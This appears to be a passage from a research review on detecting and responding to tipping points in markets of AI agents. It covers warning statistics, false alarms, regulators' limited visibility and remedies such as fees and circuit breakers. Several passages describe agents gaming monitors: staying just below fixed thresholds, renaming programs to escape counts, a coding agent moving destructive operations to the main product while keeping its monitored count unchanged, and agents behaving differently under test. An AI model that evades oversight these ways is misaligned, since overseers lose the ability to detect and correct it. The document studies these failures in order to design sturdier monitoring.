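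Since nobody can foresee the critical disturbance from past fluctuations, Kuehn and colleagues try to detect the escape soon after it begins. The departure is exponential at first, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. At the monthly copying rate used earlier, Reset's share would double about every seven months. Starting from 0.1%, it would take 23 months to reach 1% and almost four years to reach 10%. A monitor that plotted each new strategy's share on a logarithmic scale could detect the steady slope while the strategy was still rare. It would have to recognise the strategy as new, and enough sellers would have to use it to distinguish the slope from chance variation.

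The researchers tried this approach on a simulated network whose agents copied successful strategies and dropped links to others. As agents changed their links faster, steady cooperation gave way to oscillations, and later to long spells of almost full cooperation interrupted by outbreaks of defection. Before the oscillations, variance rose in one of the two quantities they tracked, but the share of cooperators showed no clear pattern. Before some of the later outbreaks, the slope of the logarithmic distances changed as predicted. The researchers pointed out these changes on a graph but did not set an alarm threshold.

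Kuehn and colleagues set an alarm level for measles records from 60 British cities between 1944 and 1966. An alarm counted as correct if, within the next two and a half months, cases exceeded 10% of the largest outbreak. The method did better than guessing, but they call the results "far from ideal". Short stretches of data gave noisy slopes and false alarms, while long stretches included so much of the quiet period that the method missed most outbreaks.

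### Chance and sudden shocks

Critical slowing down gives warning only when a system approaches the threshold gradually. A model update that moves a block of agents across the threshold in a day gives no such warning, however closely a monitor studies the earlier fluctuations. Boettiger and colleagues describe similar cases in nature, such as lakes where floods caused switches between states with many and few invasive plants.

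Chance can also tip a population while conditions stay the same. When c is 1.2, a run of random copying can carry a market of 50 sellers past the threshold. Recovery is slow in such a market, but it doesn't become slower before the tip, so there is no trend to detect. Boettiger and colleagues cite a study that attributed 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age to chance after finding no slowing in ice-core records, although later work disagreed.

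Studying only populations that tipped makes the warning signals seem more reliable than they are. When a market tips by chance, its last few months are an unlucky run in one direction. Successive observations during such a run are very similar, so autocorrelation rises even though the market's stability has not changed. A fair test also has to include similar runs that turned back before the threshold, which a collection of past collapses leaves out.

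For chance tipping, estimating the probability of crossing is more useful than searching for trends. Shi, Serdukova and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric early warning indicator from stochastic separatrix structure*, develop such an estimate for sudden algal blooms under Arctic ice, where strong noise and short records make the usual statistics unreliable. They use a model to calculate, for every combination of temperature and algae, the probability that the system will reach the bloom state before it returns to normal. The states where this probability is one half form the boundary between the two outcomes. Noise turns this boundary into a zone with a measurable width, and the average wait for a bloom gets shorter as the zone widens. The earlier estimates of how likely Hold is to take over, starting from a given share, are the same kind of calculation. Both lack the main advantage of the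 statistical signs, which can be used without a model of the system.

Some systems approach a threshold without showing the usual statistical warning signs. Boettiger and colleagues give examples from chaotic models in which variance falls, rather than rises, before a population collapses. In another model, with juveniles, adults and predators, the usual signs appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when the random disturbances affected juveniles alone. In a market with several strategies, a monitor could likewise track a strategy that shows no warning signs.

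### Financial crashes

Financial markets offer much longer and more detailed records than AI agents do, but the evidence for warning signals in them is discouraging. An influential 2009 review reported successes in finding such signals before market transitions, but *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) reports that Guttal and colleagues (2016) found no critical slowing down before historical meltdowns, and that Diks and colleagues (2019) reached a compatible conclusion. *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions* (2024) found that before 20% falls in the price of individual stocks, volatility tended to rise weakly and autocorrelation showed no trend.

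Garcia Seuma studied seven crashes in Bitcoin perpetual futures, which are contracts that have no expiry date and let traders bet with borrowed money. When the price falls far enough, the exchange closes losing positions by selling, which pushes the price down and forces more sales. This feedback could create a tipping point. Garcia Seuma looked for rising autocorrelation in the price and in several measures of borrowing and trading, and ran each test with 39 combinations of settings. The table gives the number of combinations with a significant rise before two of the crashes.

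| | August 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 28 | 4 |
| Open interest (value of outstanding contracts) | 3 | 23 |
| Ratio of buying to selling by traders who accept posted prices | 1 | 29 |

The warning signals differed between crashes. Before the October 2025 crash, they appeared in borrowing and trading but not in the price, while the August 2024 crash showed almost the reverse. The price gave a signal before five of the seven crashes. The two exceptions followed sudden news about tariffs, which fits the theory that a shock leaves no time for slowing, but two cases are too few to establish the pattern. Rising variance was of little help because it also occurred at ordinary times.

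Before all six crashes with suitable data, the ratio of buying to selling became less variable, the opposite of what critical slowing down predicts. To check whether this was a coincidence, Garcia Seuma applied the same test to 300 ordinary periods that no crash followed. As a group, the six crashes differed clearly from these periods, but two of the six looked no different from some of them. The drop in variability therefore seems to be a real sign, but too weak to warn of a single crash. Monitors of AI markets could easily make the same comparison, since they will have many more ordinary periods than crashes.

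### Tests on AI agents

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on AI agents. The study simulated small communities of GPT-4o agents that worked in shared factories and needed resources every day to survive. Agents could cooperate, send messages, give resources away or attack each other. In some communities, about half of the agents were instructed to reject a particular value, such as benevolence.

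The researchers estimated thresholds without a payoff table by calculating the average daily change at each population size. The sizes at which the average change is zero are the community's stable and unstable resting points. The distance between the stable point and the unstable one below it measures how large a loss the community can survive. The researchers also calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of population size in runs that did not collapse.

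| Instruction to some agents | Distance to the threshold, in agents | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Reject tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Reject power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |

The two measures put the four conditions in the same order, as critical slowing down predicts. If deviations fade exponentially, the communities where agents rejected benevolence recovered about half as fast as those with no instruction. However, both measures come from the same runs, which started with 3 to 33 agents. Part of the autocorrelation may therefore reflect slow growth from a small start rather than recovery from disturbances.

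The test also compared whole conditions after the runs had finished, so it did not show whether a warning issued while a community was becoming less stable would have correctly predicted its collapse. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this with a population of AI agents and counted the false alarms. Researchers could do so by gradually lowering a payoff in some simulated markets, keeping it constant in others, and fixing the rule for raising an alarm before any of the runs.

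Zhang and colleagues' method for finding the threshold could also work on a live platform with many local markets. The operator would group markets by Hold's current share (10%, 20%, 30% and so on) and calculate the average monthly change in that share for each group. The threshold is where the direction of change reverses. The method needs some markets near the threshold, and those markets must resemble the one at risk.

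### False alarms and base rates

Even a good signal produces mostly false alarms if tipping is rare. Suppose a regulator watches 1,000 local markets, and ten of them are about to tip. A signal that detects 80% of approaching tips and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe markets would raise eight true alarms and 99 false ones. An alarm would still be informative, because it would raise the chance that a market is about to tip from 1% to about 7%.

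Improving detection hardly helps, because even if the signal detected all ten approaching tipping points, only about 9% of its alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. In *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory*, Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict whether cooperation would recover or collapse after cheaters invaded a simulated population. Under weak selection, collapse was so rare that a program that always predicted recovery would have scored well. All the networks were highly accurate, but few of their predictions of collapse were correct. Under strong selection, collapse was more common, and the networks were right only about 60% of the time unless they could observe a long stretch of the invasion.

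Boettiger and colleagues point out that how many false alarms are acceptable depends on how bad it would be to miss a real tipping point. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more tipping points but also raises more false alarms, so a monitor should report the detection rate and the false alarm rate at several thresholds instead of a single accuracy figure.

Requiring two signals to agree can sharply reduce false alarms if their errors are independent. With two signals like the one above, the regulator would detect 64% of approaching tipping points and get false alarms in 1% of safe markets. About 39% of alarms would then be true. Variance and autocorrelation are a poor pair because both come from the same record, and a single unusual month can raise both. Slower recovery and a shorter distance to the threshold are a better pair when the payoffs come from simulation, because an error in the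 simulator doesn't affect how quickly the real market recovers.

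## Acting on a warning

The eighth claim in the case for early warning is that signals stay reliable once people act on them. No study has tested this on a live population of AI agents, so the evidence comes from theory, simulations and experience with other monitored systems. A warning also has to reach someone who can observe the market and respond before it tips.

### Who can see enough

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. On a shared platform, the operator can map which agents influence which. Reid and colleagues say this kind of monitoring "does not transfer" to open environments, because no operator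 sits between the participants.

Even where someone has a good view, it is partial.

| Observer | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Platform operator | Prices, sales and accounts on its own platform | Users' instructions, model versions, other platforms |
| Financial regulator | Orders and trades from many firms | The models and prompts behind the orders |
| Model developer | Instructions and outputs on its own service, dates of updates | Rivals' models, what its users earn |

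A developer cannot see what its model does when users run it on their own computers. Payment companies have some of the missing information. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. This helps to count agents but does not identify their strategies.

Financial regulators can demand data, but in late 2026 some were still working out how their rules apply to agents. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets, scheduled a panel on that question for 28 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*). Hong Kong's securities regulator was planning guidance based on general principles (Srinivasan, 2026, *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*). In November, Jonathan Hall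 of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading agents could collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). It is unclear how much these regulators record about the agents behind each order. If orders name only the trading firm, a regulator can't tell from them whether ten firms' agents run on the same model.

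In open environments, organisations could pool their data voluntarily, but gaps in coverage could leave the mix of strategies very uncertain. Suppose half the sellers in the Hold and Undercut market report their programs, and 30% of those sellers run Hold. Hold's share of the whole market could then be from 15% to 65%, a range that includes the tipping point at 50%.

### When agents react to the monitor

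Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the related Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people adjust to the change.

Suppose a regulator announces that it will act when Hold's share reaches 48%. If just 4% of Hold sellers escape the count, a measured share of 48% means a true share of 50%, which is the tipping point, so the regulator has no safety margin left. If 10% escape, the true share is 53% by the time the regulator acts, and the market is already moving towards all-Hold.

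The announcement can also change what sellers expect of one another. When 45% of sellers use Hold, Undercut earns more. But a seller who reads an official forecast that Hold will soon reach 55% would expect it to earn 0.1 more than Undercut, and so would have a reason to adopt it now. If enough sellers reason this way, the forecast comes true. An equally credible announcement of a fee on high prices could have the opposite effect. Publishing a warning before a remedy is ready would therefore be risky.

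If the regulator always keeps Hold below 48%, its records contain no tipped markets, so it can't tell whether its alarms were right. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe the same problem for a single agent, where a control that keeps risk low also removes the signs of misbehaviour. They propose monitoring what the agent attempts, such as the orders it drafts, before the control blocks anything. A marketplace could similarly record how many sellers ask to install Hold, including those who give up when they see the fee.

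These reactions need not ruin every signal. One seller among 1,000 changes Hold's share by only 0.1 percentage points, so it has little reason to manipulate a market-wide alarm. A software vendor that supplies 30% of sellers has both a motive and the means. Some measures are also harder to game than others. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines gaming as behaviour that improves a metric without improving welfare. Renaming a program would improve a count of Hold sellers in this way. It is harder to lower the average price buyers pay, including all charges, without making them better off. However, prices may rise only after the mix has shifted, so the measure that is hardest to game can also give the latest warning.

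### Secret thresholds and accountability

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect advanced agents to keep their behaviour just below any fixed threshold. They propose "dynamic and hidden metrics", comparable to financial audits, with trigger conditions that participants don't know.

In the pricing market, the regulator could secretly draw a new trigger at random each month between 40% and 48% Hold. A vendor that kept the Hold share at 44% would then have a 50% chance of setting off the alarm in any month and only a 1.6% chance of avoiding it for six months. At 41%, it would have a 45% chance of avoiding it for six months. The secret trigger makes it risky for a vendor to stay close to the limit, but it also causes more alarms in markets that are well below the tipping point.

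A further drawback, suggested by Kim and colleagues' simulations, is that making scores more accurate can slightly worsen the outcome. They studied federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and a server scores and rewards their contributions. In the simulation, 30% of participants gamed the scores. When the researchers reduced the weight on public tests from 100% to 20%, the gap between average score and true welfare shrank from 0.06 to 0.01. But welfare fell from 0.34 to 0.31, and participation from 67% to 60%. The researchers suggest that honest participants saw less reward for contributing.

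Keeping the trigger secret also makes the regulator less accountable. A seller can't contest a decision based on a rule it can't see, and outsiders can't check whether the regulator chose a trigger to suit a favoured company. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful interests could capture the central monitoring system, and they want several independent bodies to have the authority to investigate and intervene. As a compromise, the regulator could publish what it measures and the range of possible triggers, but keep the current trigger secret for some months before revealing it. An independent auditor could check it in the meantime. Crossing a secret trigger should start an investigation, with penalties only for breaking published rules.

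### Monitors with the same blind spots

Regulators are starting to use AI to monitor markets. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that agencies use it to track exposures and communications. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that the CFTC is developing its own tools. If agencies build on the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

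Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much this matters. Suppose N monitors each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

If their errors are independent, five monitors reduce the variance to 20% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five monitors reduce it only to 60%, and no number of monitors can reduce it below 50%, the level two independent monitors would reach. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so researchers would still have to measure the correlation between real monitors.

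A blind spot shared by several monitors is worse than shared noise. Nagaraj and Lee describe monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record their targets. If the agent moves from a test area to the main product while keeping the count the same, adding more of these monitors won't reveal the move. For the same reason, agreement between monitors can give false confidence. If three monitors each miss 20% of approaching tipping points, all three would miss the same one 0.8% of the time if their misses were independent, but 20% of the time if they had the same blind spot.

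Using different models only partly solves the problem, because the same false log can mislead them all. It would be better to combine different sources, such as posted prices, completed sales and the responses of Hold sellers to test agents. A monitor should also not run on the same automatically updated model as the agents it watches, because one update could then change both the market and the measurement on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee note that using the median of the monitors' estimates, instead of the average, protects against a few compromised monitors. The median's variance is about 57% higher, however, so the same precision requires about 57% more monitors.

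### Remedies after an alarm

A regulator can change the payoffs, slow the agents down, or limit how many of them use one strategy or model. Only changing the payoffs can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose Hold sellers pay a fee each time they meet a rival, and can't pass it on to buyers. The fee is subtracted from Hold's advantage of 2x − 1, so it must exceed 2x − 1 to reverse the direction of selection.

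| Hold's share when the fee starts | Fee needed to reverse the trend |
|---|---|
| 52% | More than 0.04 |
| 60% | More than 0.20 |
| 80% | More than 0.60 |
| 100% | More than 1.00 |

Acting when Hold is at 52% therefore requires only 1/25 of the fee needed once every seller has adopted it. But the smallest effective fee works slowly. If sellers review their programs monthly and copy at the rate used earlier, a fee of 0.3 takes about 11 months to bring Hold from 60% down to 50%, while a fee of 0.6 takes about four. Once Hold is below 50%, the regulator can remove the fee and the market will continue towards all-Undercut.

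Tomašev and colleagues suggest fees of this kind for other harms. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with redundant text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else, so it would pay more the closer its text is to existing entries. They also suggest deposits that agents would lose if an independent overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently.

Penalties can also be too strong. Kim and colleagues advise operators to set penalties between the lowest level that deters harmful gaming and the highest that still allows useful cooperation. In their simulation, raising the penalty fivefold increased welfare only from about 0.32 to 0.34, so finding a penalty that does no damage is easier than finding one that solves the problem. Audits can make penalties more effective. If each extra audit adds less than the one before, an operator who always audits the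 most useful remaining target achieves at least 63% of the maximum benefit.

Contracts are another way to change payoffs, and they raised cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments. They could help users of an overloaded service, but sellers might use them to keep prices high.

Slowing agents down gives more time to respond but doesn't move the tipping point. Tomašev and colleagues propose tiered circuit breakers, ranging from higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Slowing is most useful against sudden changes. Suppose 43% of sellers run Hold, and a model update would raise the share to 56% in a day. If the vendor introduced the update in ten equal weekly steps, the share would still be just below 50% after five steps, leaving time to stop the rollout.

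Limiting how many agents use one model can prevent such jumps. If no model serves more than 5% of sellers, a single update can't move Hold's share by more than five percentage points. The limit has to be smaller than the distance to the tipping point, and it fails if apparently separate products share an underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that it is necessary to limit shared dependence on one model in advance, since monitoring can't remove the risk that all its users fail together.

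### Testing a remedy first

A regulator can test a remedy by adding it to the simulator, estimating the payoffs again and solving the new game. The studies of spoofing tested hiding order-book prices this way. The test also has to include strategies that become attractive only under the remedy.

The three-program version of the pricing market shows why. With 60% of sellers on Hold, 39% on Undercut and 1% on Reset, imitation leads every seller to Hold. A regulator who tested a fee of 0.3 on Hold with only Hold and Undercut in the market would expect it to restore low prices. But when Reset is also present, the fee makes Hold shrink, so Hold no longer displaces the Undercut sellers that Reset profits from. Reset always earns 0.5 more than Undercut, so every seller ends up on Reset. Each then earns 4, so prices have probably stayed high. A fee based on the prices sellers charge, whichever program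 they use, would be harder to avoid.

Test results can also become outdated. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of rivals and six months later competes with dozens that have adapted. The remedy adds to this problem by giving agents a reason to change. An agent may also behave differently in a test than in the real market.

Trying the rule in some randomly chosen local markets would add evidence that a simulator can't provide. The regulator should keep measuring after the trial, since sellers may take longer to find a way around the rule than to react to it.

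### An automatic switch

Kim and colleagues propose a system that changes the rules without waiting for a decision. In their model of federated learning, the shared model becomes less useful as organisations leave, which encourages others to leave too, so participation has a tipping point. The system raises an alarm only if three measures cross their thresholds together. The following example uses invented values for a platform where participation falls steadily from 72% to 62% over five rounds.

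| Measure | Threshold | Current value |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in participation per round | −1.5 points or lower | −2 points |
| Variance of participation over the last five rounds | 8 or higher | 10 |
| Largest group of participants linked by suspicious behaviour | 10 or more | 12 |

All three conditions hold, so the platform switches from its normal rules to safer ones, with more audits, less disclosure of scores, or scoring that is harder to manipulate. To avoid switching back and forth, it returns to the normal rules only when participation is well above the level that triggered the switch. For example, if the tipping point is 50% and participation normally settles at 80%, the safer rules might start when participation falls to 55% and end when it recovers to 75%.

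Kim and colleagues prove that such a switch can keep participation above the tipping point, but they assume that the tipping point is known and that the switch occurs whenever participation comes close to it. Their three-part alarm doesn't use the tipping point, and would miss a collapse in which organisations left because of rising costs and nobody behaved suspiciously. The proof also leaves out random shocks, so it doesn't cover a drop in participation from 57% to 48% in one round.

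The first two measures overlap as well. A steady fall of two points per round produces a variance of 10 over five rounds, even without fluctuations around the trend. The safe rules could also become permanent if participation settles at 65% under them, because returning to normal requires 75%.

The design tracks how many organisations take part, which can be a poor guide to how they behave. When 30% of participants gamed the scores, participation fell by about a third, from 95% to 64%, but welfare fell by two thirds. A version for the pricing market could instead track Hold's share, impose a fee of 0.3 when that share reaches 45%, and remove the fee when it falls to 35%. The fee would move the tipping point from 50% to 65%, which leaves room for measurement errors and sudden increases. Someone would still have to watch for programs such as Reset.

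### Time to respond

Hold takes 23 months to grow from 51% to 60% if sellers review their programs monthly. If their agents review them daily, it takes 23 days, and if hourly, 23 hours. A regulator that needs six months to confirm a trend and a year to introduce a fee could act in time if reviews are monthly, but not if they are daily or hourly.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* points out that bank supervision largely assumes a model's behaviour stays stable between periodic reviews. Tomašev and colleagues argued in *Virtual Agent Economies* that real-time human oversight will often be impossible, so safeguards must be in place beforehand. These safeguards need to include legal powers as well as software. Reid and colleagues note that no organisation can halt a failure spreading across several platforms, and that an operator who tried might lack legal protection.

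Nagaraj and Lee express the condition for a timely response as a race, in which detection and reaction together must take less time than the system needs to reach its limit. If a monitor looks every Δ seconds and gains an amount of information I from each look, detection takes on average

Δ × (1/2 + ln(1/α)/I),

where α is the accepted false-alarm level. In their example, a trading agent would reach its risk limit in 20 seconds. With Δ = 0.1, I = 0.2 and α = 0.001, detection takes 3.5 seconds and reaction another 0.05. The monitor wins easily, but by the same formula it would lose if it looked less often than about every 0.57 seconds. Reducing α to one in a million doubles the detection time to about seven seconds, so fewer false alarms mean later warnings.

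No reaction is fast enough to prevent harm that is immediate and irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee assume that monitoring and intervention don't affect the rate of such events. If that rate is a constant 1% a month, the probability of an event over two years is 21%, however many monitors there are. The remedy is to remove the dangerous action in advance or delay its effect. For example, a shared resource that one round of heavy use would destroy needs a hard limit on use, whereas a price rise can be reversed.

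When there is time to act, the response should depend on the cost of being wrong. Suppose each pair of sellers meets once a month, and the combined total for sellers and buyers per meeting is 18 in all-Undercut and 14 in all-Hold, as before. A tip that lasts two years then costs 96 per pair. A temporary measure that costs 3 and reliably prevents the tip is worthwhile if the chance of tipping exceeds 3%. Pausing the market for three months costs 54, so it is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 56%. In the earlier example, one alarm meant a 7% chance and two independent alarms meant a 39% chance. Both are high enough to justify the temporary measure but too low to justify the pause.

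That conclusion depends on whose losses count. Buyers lose 10 a month from a tip and 14 a month from a pause. If the regulator counted only buyers' losses, a three-month pause would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a tip exceeded 17.5%, and two independent alarms would be enough to justify it.
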